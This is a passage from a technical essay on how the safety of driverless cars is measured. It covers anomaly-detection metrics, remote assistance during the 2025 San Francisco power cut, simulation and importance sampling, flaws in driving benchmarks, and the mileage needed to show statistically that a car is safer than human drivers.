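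Cross-checks compare independent sources. Lidar may detect something solid where the camera network has labelled empty road, or the map may show a traffic light where the camera detects none lit. Cross-checks are probably the best protection against a confident error, because the lidar's measurement doesn't depend on the camera network's confidence. They fail when both sources make the same error, and they raise false alarms whenever roadworks make the map out of date.

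No method copes well with an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts. When an officer waves traffic through a red light, the person, the junction and the light all have ordinary features, the sensor readings are consistent, and every network in an ensemble may output the same wrong decision to stay stopped. Adapting the model while driving has the same problem if the adaptation relies on the network's own uncertainty.

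### How good are the detectors?

Road-anomaly benchmarks ask a detector to score every pixel of a street image, and compare the scores with a human's outline of the strange object. Researchers mostly report three numbers:

- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%.
- The false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of normal pixels that the detector flags when engineers set its threshold low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.
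- Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are anomalous, averaged over thresholds.

Fishyscapes, a standard benchmark, has a "Static" part with objects pasted into street scenes and a "Lost & Found" part with real objects on the road, many of them small. *LARAD* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 0.04% and an AUROC of 99.82% on Static. Its average precision is 97.97% on Static but 77.81% on Lost & Found, where an older method, PixOOD, reached 93.55%. On the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, where unusual things can appear anywhere in the picture, LARAD's FPR95 was 2.51% and the best competitor's was 1.98%. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) got 2.89% on the same track without retraining the underlying network.

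A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms, because normal pixels vastly outnumber anomalous ones. The method in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) has an AUROC of 96.0% on Lost & Found, but an average precision of only 69.5%. In the lidar test set in *ReinSeg* (2026), for example, 87,499 of the 193,879,969 points in 1,960 scans are anomalous, or about 45 of the 99,000 points in an average scan. A detector that caught 95% of the anomalous points with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 42 anomalous points and nearly 1,000 normal ones per scan.

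Pixel-level error rates are also hard to translate into how often a car would get a false alarm. A detector that wrongly flags 2.5% of pixels could be flagging every pixel in one image out of 40 and none in the others, or a small patch in every image. A car could drive normally most of the time with the first detector but would get constant alarms from the second.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one scene in 10,000 is dangerously unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these scenes and falsely flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 scenes, it catches 0.95 dangerous scenes on average and raises 0.05 × 9,999 ≈ 500 false alarms, or about 526 false alarms for each true one. If the car assesses a new scene every tenth of a mile, it gets a false alarm about every two miles.

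Engineers can raise the threshold, but the detector will then miss more dangerous scenes. How many more depends on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes that the scores of dangerous and ordinary scenes follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the 95% and 5% above. This detector would have an AUROC of 99%.

| Ordinary scenes flagged | Dangerous scenes caught | False alarms per true one | Miles between false alarms |
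|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 526 | 2 |
| 1% | 83% | 120 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 17 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 33% | 3 | 1,000 |

The number of false alarms is tolerable only at the strictest setting, where the car misses two-thirds of the dangerous scenes and most of its alarms are still false.

Whether the car should act on an alarm depends on how much harm the action could do. With 526 false alarms for each true one, stopping every time makes sense only if the average harm prevented by a justified stop is more than 526 times the average harm done by a needless one. Needless stops do harm mainly when somebody runs into the back of the car. Easing off the accelerator does far less harm, so a car can do it on much weaker evidence. The sensible design is to slow the car for a weak alarm and stop it only for a strong or lasting one. Requiring an alarm to last for several frames filters out random flickers,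 but not the false alarms caused by something like a shiny tanker, which triggers the detector for as long as it is in view.

### Slowing, stopping and pulling over

Slowing down shortens the car's stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues' formula gives 26 metres at 30 mph on dry asphalt and about 14 metres at 20 mph. Slowing down also gives the sensors more time to collect data before the car reaches whatever triggered the alarm, and many ambiguous shapes become clear at closer range.

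If the doubt remains, the car needs to reach a minimal risk condition. It can pull over to the kerb or shoulder, or stop in its lane with the hazard lights on. Pulling over gets it out of traffic, but requires the software to find a clear path and space, possibly with the same perception system that has just failed. Stopping in the lane requires little more than working brakes, but leaves a stationary car where other drivers don't expect one. That may be acceptable on a quiet street, but is very dangerous on a freeway or a level crossing.

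On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise said in its recall report to NHTSA that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, and so moved the car out of the lane.

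Pulling over would have been reasonable if the collision had been the one the software inferred. The software misperceived the crash, and its fallback response then caused a second injury. A human driver would very probably have known a person was under the car, or at least got out to look. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and in November the company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. No simple rule, such as "always stay put" or "always clear the lane", would be safe in every case, so a car has to understand the scene even to choose a safe way to stop.

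### When every car asks at once

Remote assistance lets a person help with cases the software can't settle. A Waymo car sends a request, the next free agent looks at the scene and replies, and the software decides whether to use the advice. Waymo (2026) stated that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that it affected 130,000 customers at one point. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a human agent for confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a spike in confirmation requests created a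 backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion, and videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over, and returned them to its depots in waves.

Seventy agents can be ample on a normal day and hopelessly few in a power cut. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, and an agent needs 30 seconds to deal with it (both figures are only illustrative). At any moment a given car has a request open with probability *q* = 1/120, so on average 25 agents are busy. With *n* cars, the variance of that number is

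*nq*(1 − *q*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two cars' requests. If the cars are independent, *ρ* is zero and the standard deviation is about 5. Seventy agents are then nine standard deviations above the average, and the operator could reasonably think about cutting staff. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation to 28, and 70 agents are only 1.6 standard deviations above the average.

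Requests for help are far more correlated in a power cut. If 500 cars send a request at the same moment, 70 agents need eight rounds of 30 seconds, or four minutes, to answer them all. By then the first cars have reached the next junction without working traffic lights and joined the queue again. The waiting cars also slow the traffic, including other Waymos. A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. Remote assistance that handles each car separately isn't suited to that.

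Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are not entirely separate, because the requests came from the software. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, when the fleet was small. It is now giving the cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively, and revising its emergency procedures.

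That should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a bad map update would prompt other kinds of requests from every car at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Cars send their requests over those networks, so extra agents can't help a car that has lost its connection. Even if stopping is safe for a single car, hundreds of cars stopped on the routes that fire engines need may endanger the city.

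Operators can match the number of cars on the road to the remote help available. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will withdraw cars from service, call in more staff or move work to another centre if necessary. Cars also need a fallback for when nobody answers. Interiano (2026) told Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody responds to one of Aurora's driverless lorries, the lorry should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

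### How unsupervised is a car with remote help?

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he asked refused to say how often their vehicles need remote help. May Mobility argued that without a standard definition the numbers would not be comparable and could mislead. This objection has some merit, since a request may concern anything from a dirty seat to a blocked road. Waymo told the senator that its software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. It would be more informative to know how often an agent's advice changes what the car does. Markey asked for that too, but Waymo withheld it as a trade secret.

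The staffing figures put only a loose limit on the missing rate. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week in February, or about 24,000 an hour. At 30 seconds per request, 70 agents working without a pause could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The true rate of answered requests is presumably far lower, but the published ratio of about 43 cars to one agent is compatible with anything from one request every few miles to one every few thousand.

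Remote assistance doesn't by itself make driving supervised. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests, and a delay in their advice shouldn't cause a collision, because the software keeps driving. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. Markey's office treats the longer delay as a safety risk and cites research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research is weak evidence about advice on a question such as whether a road is closed, since the answer rarely changes in a quarter of a second.

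The risk of wrong advice is more serious. The companies all told Markey that their software would reject dangerous suggestions, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The software can reject advice that conflicts with its own interpretation of the scene, but this check is weaker when it requested help because its confidence in that interpretation was low.

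Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, therefore argues that what matters is the combined safety of the car and its remote assistant. This is right for judging the service, since passengers have no reason to care which of them got the car past an obstacle. But the combined record, like that of a supervised car, includes human help, so it is a poor basis for judging the software or predicting how the service will cope when requests for help outnumber assistants.

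Remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates, goes further. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. The company has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph, but no agent had used it outside training. Tesla allows remote driving, which its letter to Markey describes as a last resort. According to the letter, an operator can take control only when the car's speed is 2 mph or less, and can then drive it no faster than 10 mph.

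Several of these interventions have ended in crashes. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), an operator took over a stuck Tesla in Austin in July 2025 and drove it up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator in Austin hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor on board. In May, an operator trying to get an empty car out of a dead-end road in Houston struck a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. No one was hurt in the January and May crashes.

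By November, remote operators had been driving in five Tesla crashes, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a financial newsletter critical of Tesla. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not go on before the operator took over. The newsletter examined more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 and found none that described a remote operator driving at the time of a crash.

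Every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek remarks, because crash reports only cover collisions. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many interventions went well. The crashes also don't prove that the cars fall short of Level 4, which requires a car to reach a safe stop by itself but not to resume driving by itself. They do show that Tesla's service relies on people to drive some cars out of trouble, and that this can go wrong even at walking pace.

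Such cases are easy to overlook in the regulator's data. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of the January record, lists the automated system as "Verified Engaged" and the operator type as "None", although the written account describes a teleoperator taking control. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the Houston record also lists the system as engaged, but gives the operator type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)". Until May 2026 Tesla had the written accounts redacted as confidential, so a search of the public data for remote drivers would have missed the January crash.

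## How can very rare failures be found and counted in simulation?

In a simulator, developers can put a car through dangerous traffic as often as they like without hurting anyone. The simplest way to measure its failure rate is to run the driving software through random samples of simulated everyday traffic and count the failures. This takes an enormous number of runs when failures are rare.

If a run fails with probability *p*, then *n* runs produce about *np* failures, give or take √(*np*). The relative error in the estimate of *p* is about 1/√(*np*), so an error of 10% takes 100 failures, or about 100/*p* runs. For a failure that happens once in a million runs, that means 100 million runs. At 30 seconds each, they add up to about 95 years of simulated driving, and strictly speaking the developer has to start again after every change to the software.

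### Making danger common and correcting for it

Nearly all of those runs are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator and then corrects the count. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a traffic situation *x* on real roads and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulator. Then

failure probability ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

where *I* is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio *P*/*q* is the weight of the run.

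Suppose the car ahead brakes violently in one run out of 10,000, and the tested car hits it in 1% of those runs. The true crash probability is then one in a million. If the simulator instead makes the car ahead brake violently in half of all runs, about 10,000 out of 20,000 runs include violent braking and about 100 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million. The error is still about 10%, with 5,000 times fewer runs.

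The reduction in runs depends on correctly guessing which conditions cause crashes. Suppose the car also crashes in ordinary traffic, without any violent braking, once in ten million runs. The 10,000 ordinary runs will almost certainly contain no such crash, and the estimate will be about 9% too low. If one occurs, its weight is 0.9999/0.5, or about 2, and the crash raises the estimate a hundredfold.

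This gets much worse when many road users act over many time steps, because the weight of a run is the product of *P*/*q* over every choice that every road user makes. Suppose each car makes a choice ten times a second, and a simulator makes the seemingly mild change of doubling the chance of some manoeuvre from 1% to 2% in each choice. The mean squared weight of one choice is then 0.01²/0.02 + 0.99²/0.98, or about 1.005. For a whole run, it is this number raised to the power of the number of choices. As a rule of thumb, this is how many weighted runs carry as much information as one unweighted run.

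| Altered cars | Length of run | Choices | Weighted runs worth one unweighted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 100 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 10 seconds | 800 | 59 |
| 8 | 40 seconds | 3,200 | 12 million |

In the last row, a few runs carry nearly all the weight, so the estimate varies widely depending on whether one of them ends in a crash. The rule of thumb doesn't account for the benefit of seeing more crashes, but this is unlikely to make up for a factor of 12 million. Liu and Feng note that many testing methods can therefore handle only short scenes with few moving road users.

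### Background cars that learn when to be dangerous

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), kept the weights stable over longer drives. Their background cars behave like drivers in large Michigan datasets nearly all the time. During that normal driving, *q* equals *P*, so the ratio is 1 and leaves the weight unchanged. Every tenth of a second, a safety measure identifies the nearby car most able to cause a crash within about a second, and the manoeuvre that would cause it. A neural network sets only the probability that this car carries out that manoeuvre.

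The network learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives rewards. The reward is zero for a run without a crash and negative for a run with one. The penalty for a crash is the product of two weights, one calculated from the probabilities the network is learning and the other from those used to collect the data. A crash has a large weight when the simulator produces it too rarely compared with real roads, so the penalty trains the network to produce it more often. Maximising the reward minimises the variance of the estimated crash rate.

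Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because of the curse of rarity. Dense reinforcement learning deletes every moment when the background cars could not change the chance of a crash, then joins the remaining moments so that the outcome of a run is linked directly to the decisions that led to it. In a preliminary experiment, eight cars were trained only to make the tested car crash. This method removed 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. A network trained on all the data did not improve.

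Feng and colleagues collected the training data with a fixed policy that carries out the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time. This choice matters a great deal for whether the result can be trusted, because the network underestimated the crash rate when it collected its own data. A network that collects its own data gets no examples of the kinds of crash its policy never produces, and it can increase its reward by avoiding crashes that are hard to evaluate.

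The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
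| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The short highway test is the most convincing, because the team also did it the slow way. In 234 million runs of ordinary traffic, the simulated car crashed about once every 6.3 million runs. In trained traffic it crashed once every 311. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed, and so did the breakdown by type of crash and by severity. The same trained traffic also sped up the testing of a second car model about a thousandfold without any retraining. (The counts leave out the runs that trained the traffic in the first place.)

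On the test tracks, Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove a real Lincoln among virtual cars. These tests gave the well-known factor of 100,000, but they are weaker evidence. Feng and colleagues used simplified traffic models to keep the number of laps manageable, and the car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so its cameras and lidar did not have to detect them. In all of the tests, the danger came from other vehicles on roads of various shapes. To count failures caused by weather, failing sensors or strange objects, the method would need models of each, with realistic frequencies.

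### Looking for the likeliest failure

A developer who wants to fix failures may not need to know how often they occur. Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to self-driving cars in 2018, searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. The search algorithm controls disturbances such as a pedestrian's movements or errors in the sensor data. It receives a large penalty if a run ends without a failure, and a small penalty for each disturbance, which increases as the disturbance becomes less likely. A failure in which a pedestrian hesitates and then walks on therefore scores better than one in which a pedestrian sprints in front of the car.

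The search returns the failing run with the highest *P*(*x*), while the failure rate is the sum of *P*(*x*) over all failing runs. If the likeliest failure has a probability of one in a billion and ten others are about as likely, the car fails roughly once in 90 million runs. If there are 10,000 others, it fails about once in 100,000. The search result looks the same in both cases. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove the car is safe either, because the algorithm may have got stuck.

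Searching for crashes also finds some that nobody could have avoided. In one run of Feng and colleagues' preliminary experiment, three background cars boxed in the tested car until it hit one of them. It makes little sense to call that a software failure without asking how a good driver would have done in the same situation.

### Would an attentive human have crashed?

Waymo answers this with a reference driver. As *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains, the company simulates conflicts that another road user starts, and runs both its own software and a model of a human through them. The model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict": a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. Its response time comes from measurements of real drivers whose eyes were on the road, and takes roughly the form

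response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

where the ramp-up time is how long the conflict takes to become obvious. Changing *a* is like choosing a faster or slower percentile of the population, so Waymo can make the test as strict as it wants. The software has to compare well both on collisions and on collisions likely to injure somebody.

In the best-known application, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that had happened in and around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and put a simulated Waymo in the place of the drivers involved. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe, and in the rest another vehicle hit it from behind. In 2022, Waymo compared its software with NIEON in the role of the other driver. The Waymo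 software avoided 75% of the crashes and cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON avoided 62.5% and cut the risk by 84%.

A car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will not start most fatal crashes, so the perfect score in the first role is less impressive than it sounds. The comparison with NIEON is a harder test, because NIEON drives better than the average human, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. But the scenarios all come from fatal crashes involving human drivers, so they include few of the situations that humans handle easily and a driverless car gets wrong, such as a flooded road or a flagger's signal.

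The results also depend on how closely the simulated car's braking and steering match the real car's. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes closed-course tests of such assumptions.

### What closed-loop benchmarks reward

Academic researchers mostly compare systems on public benchmarks. Bench2Drive has become the standard benchmark for end-to-end driving in closed loop, where the car's own actions change what it sees next. It has 220 short routes covering 44 types of situation. Its metrics include CARLA's driving score and a success rate, which is the share of routes the car finishes in time without a traffic violation.

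The driving score can reward bad driving. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, blocked a road with two parked cars, leaving a gap too narrow to pass. A driving system that pushed through, scraping the cars, averaged 52.2. The systems that correctly stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6 because they never finished the route.

Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found more problems in Bench2Drive. Its comfort score checks each second for harsh movements, so a stationary car always passes. Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with time spent stationary. More seriously, the benchmark's default controller often replaces the model's own steering with steering towards the next point on the route. Without this help, UniAD's driving score on a ten-route subset fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while that of another well-known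 network, VAD, hardly changed. A dummy that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the next point scored 48.6.

NAVSIM sits between a recording and a closed loop. It simulates the car following the network's four-second path, but never lets the network change its mind. In the first version, other road users simply repeat their recorded movements. *MORE* (2026) gives the formula for the score:

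score = *NC* × *DAC* × (5 *EP* + 5 *TTC* + 2 *C*)/12

*NC* stands for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, *DAC* for staying on the drivable area, *EP* for progress, *TTC* for keeping enough time before a possible collision, and *C* for comfort. *NC* and *DAC* multiply the rest of the score, so leaving the drivable area makes the score for that scene zero.

The human drivers in the recordings score 94.8. *EponaX* (2026) reports that they get 100 for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress. *DriveZero* (2026), a camera-only system from the carmaker Xiaomi, scores 95.3 and so "surpasses" the human. The humans already get full marks for safety in this formula, so a higher score has to come almost entirely from progress, where DriveZero must average at least 88.7. Its higher score therefore reflects slightly faster progress along the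 road, which isn't usually what people mean by better driving.

DriveZero is far from perfect on harder tests. NAVSIM's second version adds checks such as obeying traffic lights, and its "navhard" test also starts the network from simulated positions near the end of its first plan, as *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) describes. DriveZero scores 57.1 on navhard and 46.6 on HUGSIM, a closed-loop test that rebuilds recorded scenes in three dimensions. Both were the best published results as of September. *WorldOcc* (2026) cites a recent finding that NAVSIM's score does not always rank systems in the same order as closed-loop tests.

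Results on Bench2Drive are similar. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reached a driving score of 97.7 and a success rate of 92.7% in November, slightly better than a rule-based expert that reads the exact positions of everything from the simulator. The system combines an existing driving network, AutoMoT, with separate routines for tasks such as merging or passing an obstacle, and a coordinator decides which of them controls the steering and speed. AutoMoT alone scored 89.7. Between versions, coding agents studied records of the test drives and rewrote the routines, so the system had in effect practised on the benchmark. On Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes that the team kept out of this process, it scored 52, compared with 25 for AutoMoT alone. Some of the drop from 97.7 may come from the longer routes, which allow more penalties to accumulate.

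A success rate of 92.7% means that the car failed on 16 of the 220 routes. A test of this size is useful for comparing research systems, but it is far too small to measure failures that occur once in a million miles.

### Scenes from world models

CARLA's designers have to build every object and street by hand. A newer kind of simulator reconstructs a recorded drive in three dimensions, but its images look realistic only while the car stays close to the recorded path. A world model, a neural network that has learned from video how scenes develop, avoids both limits. It generates the next moment of sensor data from the previous ones and the car's latest action.

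Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe a scene in words. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo would have recorded in the same place. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The company calls the results hyper-realistic but gave no measurements to support the claim.

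*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) tested NVIDIA's world model by running four driving systems through 501 scenes each, once in the world model and once in a reconstruction of the real recording. The two simulators ranked the systems in the same order by collisions and departures from the road. This is encouraging, but three of the four systems were the same network with one, two or four cameras, so the order was not hard to get right. The test counted incidents only while the car was within 4 metres of its recorded path. Within that range, the reconstruction is a good stand-in for reality, as NVIDIA argues, but a world model is most useful beyond it.

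The quality of generated video also declines as a scene goes on. It is usually measured by the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real video, and lower is better. In OmniDreams, the distance rose from 95.5 over the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 over the last five. It is unclear how much this matters for testing. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, questions whether a lower distance makes a better simulator, since a convincing video can still show a car braking in a way that no real car would.

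Researchers can check behaviour more directly by comparing it with recordings. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compares the distributions of measures such as time to collision and peak acceleration for 1,715 simulated vehicles with those for the recorded ones. This works for common events such as drivers reacting to a lane change, but there are presumably no recordings of an elephant reacting to a robotaxi. The evidence for realism is therefore weakest for the rare scenes that make world models attractive.

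A world model that generates an elephant in the road also doesn't provide a trustworthy estimate of how often that happens. If the simulated car hits the elephant, the developer has found a failure, but importance sampling requires *P*(*x*), the probability of that scene in real driving. Someone has to estimate that probability from other evidence.

### Situations missing from the simulator

Every failure rate estimated in a simulator depends on its scenario model, which determines which situations can occur and how often. If the model makes violent braking ten times too rare, the crashes caused by violent braking will also be ten times too rare. If the model leaves out a situation, the simulation will miss the failures that situation causes. In both cases, more runs narrow the error bars, but the estimated rate stays too low.

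Testing only on familiar scenarios can miss many failures, as *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) showed. It added 17 new kinds of situation to CARLA and paired each of 100 new routes with an ordinary one in the same place. The success rates of seven driving models were on average 22.8% lower on the new routes than on the ordinary ones. In one scenario, a wall blocks the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models went from near-perfect scores to zero there, including one with lidar, which measures the distance to the wall regardless of what is printed on it.

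Those failures could be counted because somebody thought of the wall. For situations that nobody has thought of, the Good–Turing estimate gives at least a rough idea of how much is missing. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed it during wartime codebreaking. Take a log of *N* surprising situations that a fleet has met, sort them into kinds, and let *N*₁ be the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The chance that the next surprise will be of a kind not yet in the log is about

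*N*₁/*N*

There is probably little left to discover when nearly every kind of event in the log has occurred several times, but most kinds are still missing when most of those logged have occurred only once.

Philip Koopman made a related argument in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). The distribution of surprises determines whether a car will become safe if developers keep driving it and fix every surprise it meets, as they often assume it will. Suppose two fleets each meet a surprise every 10,000 miles. One fleet's surprises come from 100 kinds of situation, and the other's come from 100,000 kinds, each a thousand times rarer. Both fleets drive 10 million miles, and their engineers then fix every kind they have seen, perfectly and without breaking anything else.

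| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 1 million miles | 1 billion miles |
| Surprises in 10 million miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | about 0 | about 990 |
| Chance that the next surprise is new | about 0% | 99% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | 220 million | 10,100 |

The first fleet has nearly solved its problem, while the second has fixed about a thousand faults and improved by only 1%. A simulator built from the second fleet's log would contain a thousand scenarios. The updated software might pass all of them, but the car would still encounter a surprise every 10,100 miles.

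Real driving is surely somewhere between these extremes, with some kinds of surprise much more common than others. A fleet operator could estimate where by counting the kinds that appear only once in its own log, though the answer depends on how finely it sorts them. "Person lying in the road" may appear a dozen times as a single kind, but dividing it by posture, clothing and lighting makes every case unique. It is sensible to count two cases as one kind if a fix for one would also have fixed the other, which engineers can test in simulation. The estimate also assumes that the next miles resemble the previous ones, so a log from Phoenix is of little use for predicting the first winter in a snowy city. And it gives a surprise that would have made the car stop for no reason the same weight as one that would have made it hit somebody.

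## How many miles does it take to show that a car is safe enough?

On real roads, a car meets situations that nobody thought to put in a simulator, and at their true frequencies. But deaths are so rare that estimating how often they happen takes an enormous number of miles. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet with three times that death rate would still have a better than one in three chance of driving 30 million miles without killing anyone.

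### The rule of three

Suppose a car has *r* events per mile on average, and they come at random. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is

(1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ exp(−*rn*)

If events occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* equals ln 20, or about 3. After *n* miles without an event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/*n* per mile.

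A million miles without an event rule out rates above about three events per million miles, because a car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record. They don't rule out lower rates, since a car that averages one event per million miles has a 37% chance of driving that far without one, and a car that averages two has a 14% chance.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to deaths. Dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

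A car as safe as a human driver would pass the test only 5% of the time, because it would average three deaths in 275 million miles. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would have to be about 13 times safer than a human. One death raises the required distance to 435 million miles, and a second raises it to 578 million.

### Why stronger claims take billions of miles

A record with no deaths only shows that the death rate is below some limit. Estimating the rate requires counting deaths, and as with simulated failures, a count of *x* has a relative standard error of about 1/√*x*. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 20%, 1.96/√*x* has to equal 0.2, so *x* is 96. At the human rate, cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to produce 96 deaths.

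Showing that a car is somewhat better than a human takes even longer. If *H* is the human death rate and *r* the car's, the distance is

*n* = *r* × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(*H* − *r*)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of finding an improvement that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.842 gives the test a statistical power of 80%, which is its chance of detecting a real improvement. For a car 20% safer than a human, the test requires 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would average about 124 deaths and the car 99, a gap of 25, while chance alone moves the car's count by about 10. Over a tenth of the distance, the averages would be 12 and 10, with a random variation of about 3, so the improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance.

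The distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the improvement. A car 5% safer than a human would need 215 billion miles.

Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, objected on a system-safety mailing list that a fleet of 100 cars is an arbitrary assumption. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify large-scale use before it starts, not whether a car already in large-scale use has turned out to be safe. Airliner regulators have the same problem, because although most large airliner types have proved safe in retrospect, the regulator has to judge at certification whether a new type will be safe.

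Jones is right that the distances are no longer absurd. A fleet that drives a million miles a day covers 275 million in nine months, and Waymo had reached 271 million by September 2026, according to an Electrek report relayed in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). But at a million miles a day, 11 billion miles would take 31 years, and Strigini's point still applies to every new car.

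### What more frequent events can show

All these distances are inversely proportional to the event rate, so common events give an answer much sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculated the following:

| Human benchmark, per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed to match it | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
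| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

Large improvements take even fewer miles to detect. In June 2026, Waymo reported statistically significant reductions in injury crashes and airbag crashes in Atlanta after 5.4 million miles. Over the same distance, human drivers would have averaged about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Having none of those crashes would have been weak evidence of greater safety, since a driver of ordinary ability would also have none about 30% of the time.

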